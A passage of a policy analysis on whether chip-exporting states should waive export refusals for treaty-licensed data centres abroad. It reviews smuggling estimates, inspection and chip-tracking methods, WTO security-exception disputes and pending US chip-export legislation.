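China is the harder problem. The November rule treats Chinese companies differently from all others, and China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". If China stayed out of the treaty, the members could keep such a limit in the annex. If it joined, as the MIRI draft assumes, its government would help write the list of restricted tenants and would be very unlikely to include its own companies. The United States would then have to accept large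 Chinese tenants in licensed facilities, under inspection, or refuse the exemption. US policy has moved towards keeping such tenants out for the past two years.

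## Can an exporting member rely on another body's inspection?

Under the draft clause, A gives up its power to refuse chips to a licensed facility in B and relies on the technical body's inspectors instead. The operator could then move the chips out of the building or run work that is not a covered purpose. A customer whom A would never supply could use the chips remotely. B's government could also take over the facility and leave the treaty. Inspectors can do a good deal about missing chips, much less about uses and customers, and very little about a takeover.

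### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's computing power.

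Epoch AI blended two estimates. For the first, it added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which came to almost 300,000, then adjusted for false accusations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

Much of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI estimates about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If 200,000 of the alleged chips really reached China (an invented figure), the total would be 2 million at a 10 percent detection rate and 250,000 at 80 percent. An earlier estimate by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred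 thousand. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, but it is weak confirmation because Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but they were worth only $13.4 million.

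For a treaty, how chips are diverted matters more than how many. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In both, the buyer was a Southeast Asian company that supposedly wanted the chips for its own data centres.

### Two buyers and their inspectors

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, and many went on to China. When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some for a US Commerce Department inspection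 that December.

One defendant, a broker, has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The case against the other two is unproven. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the defendants deceived it too.

The buyer also used false leases to suggest that it had enough data-centre space, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips. Running them would take at least 80 megawatts, at roughly 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s. An inspector would therefore have learned more from the electricity bill than from looking at boxes in a warehouse.

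Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is a less clear case. Epoch AI cites reporting that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China or have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Commerce Department agents visited the company with Singaporean officers in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to it that month.

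The Commerce Department did not move to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its blacklist of buyers, until November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several other departments had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed says it has cooperated with American inspections and hired a US law firm to verify its compliance.

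Defenders of national discretion can argue that people who staged a warehouse for the US government would also stage one for a treaty body, so A needs the power to refuse. Supporters of the exemption can answer that A's inspectors had no shared register or permanent cameras, and that A took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after visiting it. The smuggling cases don't settle the argument, because exporters generally needed no licence to send these chips to Southeast Asia at the time. No government had to approve the buyer, so either an export licence or a facility licence would have added a check.

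The investigation into Megaspeed also depended on records in the United States. Commerce officials asked Nvidia what it had sold, directly or indirectly, to Megaspeed. The exporting member would keep the power to question its sellers under any of the treaty designs, since they remain subject to its law.

### Chips that leave the building

Counting chips needs no new technology. Ansari's feasibility study of hardware controls rates on-site inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. A register that tracks each chip from manufacture to disposal needs some engineering but no fundamental research.

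Serial-number stickers would be a poor basis for the register, as the alleged replicas show. The manufacturer fuses cryptographic keys into Nvidia's H100, and Ansari describes how the chip can use them to prove that it is genuine. Inspectors could choose racks at random and check the chips this way, and a replica would fail. Nvidia designed this feature to protect cloud customers, and more research is needed to make it secure against a government that has physical possession of the chips.

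Between visits, the technical body could run the timed location checks that Belfield proposes, using trusted servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets an upper limit:

maximum distance in km = 300 × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in southern Malaysia within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It therefore cannot be in mainland China or Hainan, which are almost 2,000 kilometres away at their nearest point. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and considers the software version possible in the near term.

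The check only places a chip within a region, though. One extra millisecond of delay allows for another 150 kilometres, so the check cannot distinguish the licensed building from a warehouse in the next town. A chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off or gone, and somebody has to visit to find out which.

If chips get out, they are hard to find again. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) surveyed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concluded that monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips would stay workable as the limits on computing power tightened, but that finding hidden sites would not. Satellites can spot most data centres above about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings. They acknowledge that this figure rests on one analysis, and intelligence agencies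 may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out 10,000 to 100,000 chips going unnoticed if an operator is actively hiding a site.

These limits matter because a much smaller site could break the treaty. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days. A register that operators update every 90 days would show missing chips far too late, so the technical body would need cameras and frequent location checks to notice within a day or two.

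Even so, this is the best evidence for the exemption. If A mainly fears smuggling, permanent monitoring would help it more than the power to refuse a buyer whose paperwork looks fine.

### Customers who never touch the chips

In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that Malaysia's government was verifying the account. If the account is true, inspectors who counted the chips and checked their location would have found them all in Malaysia.

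Rented chips may add more to China's computing power than smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributes most of it to domestic companies and remote cloud access. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes remote access. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

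Operators already hold some of the necessary evidence in their billing records, which show who used how many chips and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. Customer checks, in which the operator establishes who owns a client and what it wants the computing for, are close to ready. The United States relies on such checks even for chips it allows into China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the final recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

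One operator's records can't show what a customer does elsewhere. Suppose the translation company from C rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated licensed facilities. It uses about 11.1 million TPP at each, just under a limit of 12 million like the one in the November 2026 American rule, for a total of 22.2 million. A technical body with the customer lists of every licensed facility could add the two figures. For A to do so, all the hosts would have to give it their lists, and they would be reluctant to share them with a government whose cloud companies compete with theirs.

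A's intelligence services may know things about a customer that an inspector in the machine room could not learn. Even after much work with public records, C4ADS could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have" ties to China. The case for national discretion is strongest here, because the technical body would judge the customer without A's best information.

But A can act on what it knows without refusing the whole shipment. It could give the technical body the customer's name, and the operator could drop that customer and still receive its chips. The treaty would have to limit how many names A could submit without evidence, because A could otherwise use the procedure to take away B's best customers.

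### What the chips compute

Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about sites that inspectors already know about. They expect that permanent access, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, built-in chip controls and reruns of declared work would together prevent violations. If inspectors were still in doubt, the chips would be switched off. This would protect A, but B's hospitals would lose the use of the chips.

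Their conclusion concerns treaties that limit the amount of computing. A list of covered purposes is harder to enforce. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. A more direct method is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip certifies what ran there without revealing the data. According to the work Ansari reviewed, the versions on current AI chips cannot cover many chips working together, so they are little use for a large training run. Methods that would let inspectors replay parts of a training run from saved snapshots still need research.

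Inspectors can already rerun a sample of ordinary jobs, which works better against habitual cheating than against a single lapse. If a facility declares 1,000 jobs in a month and misdescribes 20 of them, inspectors who rerun 50 at random have a nearly two in three chance of picking at least one of the 20. If it misdescribes only one, the chance is 5 percent. Such sampling is probably good enough for commercial translation, but clearly not for catching a single job that designs a weapon.

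Sending A's own inspectors instead would not help, because they would use the same instruments and have the same chance of detecting misuse. A defender of national discretion will conclude that A should be free not to ship. Supporters of the exemption can reply that A's officials know even less about how chips are used after an ordinary sale. Both points are fair, and they are another reason to start with operators, such as hospital groups, that use the chips only for their own work.

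### If B takes the building

Cameras and resident inspectors might reveal a takeover within hours, but they could not stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the dependable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. That works against a dishonest tenant, but not if B's government controls the site and the power supply. Their analysis also doesn't cover how to respond once inspectors have detected a violation.

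With the hardware locks that Scher and colleagues mention, B would no longer control the decision. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its operating licence expires. A well-equipped government laboratory might defeat the lock on a single chip, but Ansari thinks doing so for thousands would be economically implausible. The technology still needs research, and Ansari considers its political prospects speculative because importing states would object to foreign control over their infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, has no power to switch off a member's reactor.

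None of the enforcement cases above involved a government seizing chips, so they provide no evidence of how likely a takeover is. An inspection visit by A would not reveal B's intentions either, and the withdrawal terms in the draft clause would help only if B respected them.

National discretion gives A one advantage, since A could slow deliveries as soon as relations worsened, before B had broken any rule. But A would then be refusing chips because of a prediction about B's politics, which is what B wants the exemption to prevent.

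### Who should grant the facility licence

If B's own regulator grants the licences, it brings legal powers that nobody else has, such as entering buildings and prosecuting operators, but it might not use them. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister did not say until November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. B would also be policing an industry that brings it investment, and its licence would give no protection against a takeover.

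A treaty body has less of a stake in any one data centre. It could compare the exporter's records with the host's, and might have noticed a gap like the Malaysian one while it was growing. But it has no police and can enter only with the host's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who should run such a system, and how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

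The third design lets A keep a right to inspect. The United States already checks buyers abroad, and it gets access partly by threatening to stop their supply. According to the Federal Register (2025), one of the firms it acted against in September 2025 had exported American electronics to Russia and repeatedly prevented an inspection. The exemption would remove most of that threat, so the treaty would have to give A a written right of entry. B would probably ask for the same right in A's data centres, and A might find that harder to accept than the exemption.

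| Who checks | Chips moved out | Barred remote customers | Uses not covered | Takeover by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host member | Depends on B's customs and police | B may be reluctant to lose paying tenants | Few means of checking | No protection |
| Treaty body | Good protection with continuous monitoring | Can add up use across facilities but may miss hidden owners | Sampling catches repeated misuse | Early warning only |
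| Exporting member | Visits can miss what happens between them | Better intelligence, but no view of other hosts' customers | Same limits as the treaty body | Early warning, if B still lets inspectors in |

A combination would probably serve A better than any one of these. The technical body could grant the licence and run the register, B could make diversion a crime, and A could demand a visit at short notice and send an observer. A could then use any findings from the visit as evidence under paragraph 7 to suspend deliveries. The takeover risk would remain, which is a reason to keep the ceiling on chips low at first.

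A could also ask for a trial before giving up its own checks. An operator would secretly agree to hide some chips and misdescribe some jobs, and inspectors unaware of the arrangement would report what they found. A could then compare their detection rate with its own, which is about one diverted chip in four under Epoch AI's assumptions.

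## Who decides when national security overrides the exemption

Even an exporter that trusts the inspectors will want to be able to stop supplying chips in an emergency. Treaties usually allow this through a security exception, which lets a member depart from its obligations in order to protect its national security. The draft clause does not have one yet. Without one, A would have to keep supplying B while the two countries prepared for war, unless A left the treaty, and few governments with chips to sell would sign on those terms. But if A alone decides when the exception applies, it can use the exception to justify any refusal, and B's supply again depends on A's discretion. Trade negotiators faced this problem in 1947, and governments still disagree about what they settled.

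### What trade law already forbids

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, is the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another through bans or licences, and Article I requires them to treat all members alike. Kawase (2021), in *Potential Conflict between the WTO System and the Security Trade Control System*, concludes that export controls clearly break both rules, because whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the goods are going. If A and B belong to the WTO, A's refusal to license chips for B therefore needs a justification under trade law, whatever an AI treaty provides.

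Article XXI of the GATT lets a WTO member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Members may also withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

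Article XXI excuses only breaches of the GATT, so an AI treaty would need its own security exception. The treaty's drafters would probably start from Article XXI's wording, because trade ministries already know it.

### Russia's border and the four-step test

In 2014 and 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia answered that it had invoked Article XXI and that no panel could review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, argued that the words "which it considers" left the whole matter to each member and gave the panel no legal standard to apply.

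The WTO panel rejected both arguments in its 2019 report, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. It reasoned that there would be no point in listing three circumstances if a member could declare that one existed whenever it liked. The records of 1947 supported this reading. An American delegate had described the wording as a balance between allowing real security measures and preventing commercial ones "under the guise of security". The panel's test has four steps:

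1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the listed circumstances exists.
2. The member identifies the essential security interests at stake, specifically enough to show that they are genuine.
3. The panel asks whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests.
4. If it could, the member alone judges whether the measure is necessary.

For the first step, the panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise military concerns or threaten public order. The second and third steps follow from the duty to apply a treaty in good faith, which prevents a member from presenting a trade interest as a security interest.

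Russia won. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as an armed conflict, and the panel accepted Russia's vague account of its interests as "minimally satisfactory". It added that the further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific a member must be about its interests.

Suppose an AI treaty copied Article XXI and state A refused to export chips to a hospital data centre in state B during a tariff dispute. A's security defence would fail at the first step. It would probably succeed if A were instead in a military crisis with state C and feared that the data centre's operator would pass the chips to C. The panel's definition does not require the emergency to involve the buyer's country, and A would only have to show that withholding the chips was a plausible precaution.

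Kawase doubts that such a low standard can prevent abuse. But a WTO panel applying it in 2020 rejected part of Saudi Arabia's security defence in a dispute over beIN, a Qatari broadcaster whose programmes a Saudi company had pirated. The panel accepted that the break in relations with Qatar was an emergency and that keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers might be a security measure. It did not accept that security explained Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, according to ASIL's *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case*. A panel could likewise accept that A was in a crisis and still find that refusing chips to a children's hospital was unrelated to it.

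### Why the United States rejects review

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the tariffs that the United States had put on steel and aluminium in the name of national security. The panels were "not persuaded" that the situation amounted to an emergency in international relations (NTD, *US Strongly Rejects WTO Ruling on Trump-Era Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*). The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2022) replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions, a position it said the United States had held for over 70 years, and the government kept the tariffs.

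The United States also appealed, although its own blocking of new appointments has left the WTO's Appellate Body with too few members to hear cases since 2019. Under WTO rules, a ruling does not bind the losing side while an appeal is pending. The law firm alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* concludes that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely. Saudi Arabia had also appealed the 2020 ruling in its own case. An AI treaty could avoid this by making a panel's decision final whenever no appeal body can hear the case.

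In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), the United States asked WTO members to adopt a binding interpretation of Article XXI. Each member would decide for itself whether an action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. If a member invoked the exception, the panel would only record that it had done so. The United States argued that litigation over security is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential.

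The steel case seems to support this argument, since the tariffs stayed. But the ruling never became binding, so the case does not show how the United States would respond to a ruling that gave its opponents the right to retaliate. The argument also assumes that the government really considers the measure essential. A government that used security as a pretext might well reverse a refusal that became expensive.

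### Chemicals for South Korean chipmakers

The closest parallel to a refused chip shipment began in July 2019, when Japan tightened its controls on photoresists, fluorinated polyimide and hydrogen fluoride, three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make semiconductors. Exporters could previously cover many shipments with one bulk licence. From 4 July they needed an individual licence for each transaction, according to CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on export controls. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted destinations.

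Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls and cases of "improper management" that it did not disclose. South Korea replied that the real reason was political. Its Supreme Court had recently allowed victims of wartime forced labour to seek compensation from Japanese companies. Kawase points out that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and two ministers had mentioned the forced labour issue when explaining the loss of trust between the countries.

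The new licensing requirements reduced trade without a formal ban. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) found that the controls caused a large fall in Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, but not of the other two chemicals. Paragraph 2 of the draft clause would cover similar licensing paperwork for B's data centre if it had the same effect as a refusal.

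South Korea complained to the WTO in September 2019, and members created a panel in July 2020, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea-Japan trade fight moves to global dispute panel* (2020). Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's use of national security exception* reported that the United States backed Japan and said the WTO could not review Japan's national security claim.

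The panel never ruled. Kawase had expected the case to depend on the part of Article XXI about supplying a military establishment, which no panel had interpreted. The wording is broad enough to cover goods that reach an army indirectly, but Japan would have had to show that the trade was for that purpose. The ministers' remarks would have counted against Japan, though it could have pointed out that all three chemicals were on lists agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group. A panel reviewing A's refusal could similarly check whether A's ministers had linked the chips to an unrelated quarrel, and whether A treated similar facilities elsewhere in the same way.

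The two governments ended the dispute themselves in March 2023, as their relations improved. After three days of talks, Japan's trade ministry (METI) concluded that South Korea had strengthened its export controls, and it restored bulk licences for the three chemicals, according to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023). South Korea formally withdrew its complaint on 23 March, The Korea Times (2023) reported.

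Defenders of national discretion can take the outcome as evidence that diplomacy works better than litigation, as Kawase does. He calls the dispute the "wrong case" for a panel, because a strict ruling would have looked like interference in national security and a lenient one would have invited abuse. B can object that the controls lasted 44 months, most of a chip's useful life.

### China's complaint about American chips

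China requested WTO consultations over the American chip controls in December 2022, two months after they began, arguing that they broke Articles I and XI of the GATT, among other rules. In reply to Taiwan's request to join the consultations, USTR repeated that the WTO could not review national security issues. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed the case as pending in January 2026, with no entry after February 2023.

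China's reasons for not pressing the case are unclear. A victory might have achieved nothing, since the United States could have appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. China may also not want a strict ruling. In the dispute between Russia and Ukraine, it urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and to respect each member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. China now restricts exports of critical minerals and would need Article XXI to defend those restrictions.

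Neither chip dispute produced a ruling, so Article XXI has not yet forced any government to supply chips or the materials for making them.

### Four ways to write the exception

Drafters could make the exception self-judged, as the United States wants the WTO's to be. A would invoke national security, the technical body would record it, and B's complaint would end there. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, comes close to this. Its exception covers measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, with no list of circumstances. ASIL's article suggests that the general duty of good faith probably still applies. Defenders of a self-judged exception can also point out that governments rarely abused the WTO's exception, Article XXI, for decades, although nobody had settled whether panels could review its use. Kawase dates the end of that restraint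 to the first Trump administration's tariffs, and B would be signing after them.

Good-faith review would apply the WTO panel's four steps, preferably before judges from uninvolved countries, because the United States and China would sit on the treaty's own council. The list of circumstances that can justify a security claim would need updating, since Article XXI of the GATT does not clearly cover a tip that a civilian operator works for a rival's intelligence service. A treaty could add cases where credible evidence shows that chips will reach a military user or an undeclared data centre. The exporting state could describe the danger without naming its informant, but in peacetime a description as vague as Russia's would not be enough.

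The third choice lets A refuse but makes it compensate B. In 1947 the American delegate assured Australia that a member harmed by a security measure could seek "redress of some kind" even though nobody had broken the rules. The Biden administration revived the idea in December 2024, according to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). It proposed that the affected country bring a "non-violation" claim, which would restore the balance of benefits without judging the security decision. The Trump administration's 2026 proposal does not mention this remedy, and the post raises the question of whether the administration still supports it. Non-violation claims are also an "extraordinary remedy" in WTO law, according to *Resolving National Security-Related Disputes under the WTO Non-violation Remedy*.

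Requiring a country to compensate the buyer's country when it refuses a sale would correct the incentive problem in national discretion. In the earlier invented example, A refuses when the chance of diversion is above 2.5 percent, although the sale is worth making for the two countries together up to 7.5 percent. If A had to pay B the $1 billion that B loses from a refusal, refusing would cost A $1.5 billion in all, and A would refuse only above 7.5 percent.

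Trade rules usually let the injured country respond by raising its own tariffs. An AI treaty should not let B respond by suspending inspections, because that would put everyone else at risk. B would instead need money, trade concessions or chips from another member. Money would not keep the hospitals' models running if nobody else had chips to sell. A would also object to compensating B if A's suspicions were right, so B should have to repay the money if inspectors later confirm them.

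The last choice is a time limit. A could suspend deliveries on security grounds for, say, 90 days without proving anything, then have to resume them unless the technical body agreed to an extension. The 30-day pause in paragraph 7, by contrast, requires evidence that an operator has broken the rules. Ninety days is about 6 percent of a chip's four-year life. The treaty would have to stop A from starting a new suspension for the same reason on day 91. It would also need an exception for armed conflict, because no government will resume deliveries to an enemy on a fixed date.

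| Wording | A cites security during a tariff dispute | A has secret intelligence about the operator | A and B are close to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | Refusal stands | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |
| Good-faith review | A must supply | Refusal stands if A can describe a plausible danger | Refusal stands |
| Compensation | Refusal stands, but A pays | Refusal stands, and B repays A if inspectors confirm the danger | Refusal stands, and A pays unless the treaty exempts war |
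| Time limit | A must resume after 90 days | A must resume after 90 days unless the technical body agrees to an extension | Refusal stands only if the treaty makes an exception |

Good-faith review protects B best against a pretext, but two American administrations have rejected it. A time limit followed by compensation looks easier to negotiate. A could act at once, keep its evidence secret and never have to ship against its judgement, while B would know that A would have to compensate it for a long refusal. A would still have to pay when it lost, and what happened to the steel rulings gives reason to doubt that it would. Members could ask exporting states to deposit money with the technical body when they join.

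### Treaties and later statutes in American law

A promise that binds the United States internationally does not automatically bind its export officials. Treaties are part of the supreme law under the Constitution, but courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing. Otherwise Congress has to pass a statute, as it did for the defence trade treaties. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice about Mexican prisoners. The United States had promised by treaty to comply with such judgments, but no statute made them enforceable in American courts.

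For chips, the president could keep much of the promise to exempt licensed facilities without an act of Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over licences, so the department could create the exemption by regulation, as it did for listed buyers in the Emirates. But if Congress banned certain exports by statute, no regulation could waive the ban unless the statute allowed it.

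Congress can also override a treaty after approving it. The Supreme Court explained in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that a self-executing treaty and a statute have equal rank, so the later one prevails if they conflict. If a treaty relies on an implementing act, Congress can amend the act. The United States would still be in breach internationally, and B could use the treaty's dispute process, but B's operator would lose in an American court.

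When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it protected its own laws in advance by providing that any provision inconsistent with an American statute would have no effect. The Dutch constitution, by contrast, requires courts to set aside national laws that conflict with treaty provisions binding on everyone, so a Dutch promise might be easier to enforce in Dutch courts than an American promise in American courts.

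### The chip bills of 2026

Congress is close to passing three bills that would limit the president's ability to keep such a promise. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three in 2026, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included companion texts, according to Mondaq. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker whose approval negotiators still needed to put them in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of 5 December 2026, negotiators had not released the package's text and Congress had not passed it.

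Last year's attempt failed at this stage, when negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill after the White House objected, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The Senate had passed the act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. This time the White House added its own provisions to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though by early November it had not endorsed the bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

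The Chip Security Act would conflict least with a facility exemption, because its tracking requirement would produce much the same information that the treaty's inspectors need. B's operator could satisfy both if the Commerce Department shared its data with the inspectors. B might object to letting the exporter monitor its data centres permanently. Nvidia announced a similar tracking requirement on 30 November, under which foreign companies that rent out its chips must install software that can locate the chips for American audits.

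The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern could conflict with paragraph 2. If one of those countries joined the treaty and opened a licensed facility, the United States would have to break one or the other. The MIRI draft makes China a founding member, so this could happen on the treaty's first day. B would not face the ban if it was not a country of concern. But the act also targets Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, so a supplier could need permission because of B's tenants, even if those tenants kept within the limit in the treaty's annex.

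An earlier version of the act would also have required the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A president who favoured the sale could have vetoed the resolution, so Congress would usually have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The notice period is a more practical problem, because paragraph 6 gives A only 30 days to decide on a licence. The notice alone would have taken all of that time, even if officials had finished their review on the day the application arrived.

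The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, which the exemption does not, so it would not directly conflict with A's promise to B. An earlier text would have banned firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission. The act's threat to impose American controls on allies' companies still matters to B as a sign of how Congress treats friendly governments that keep their own export policies.

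If the bills pass before governments sign an AI treaty, the act that implements the treaty will have to amend them. It could also provide that later export laws do not apply to licensed facilities unless those laws expressly mention such facilities. American courts already try to read unclear statutes consistently with treaties, and this rule would give them a clearer basis for doing so. It would not stop a Congress determined to cut B off, but it could keep a broad ban aimed at smugglers from accidentally blocking a hospital's chips.
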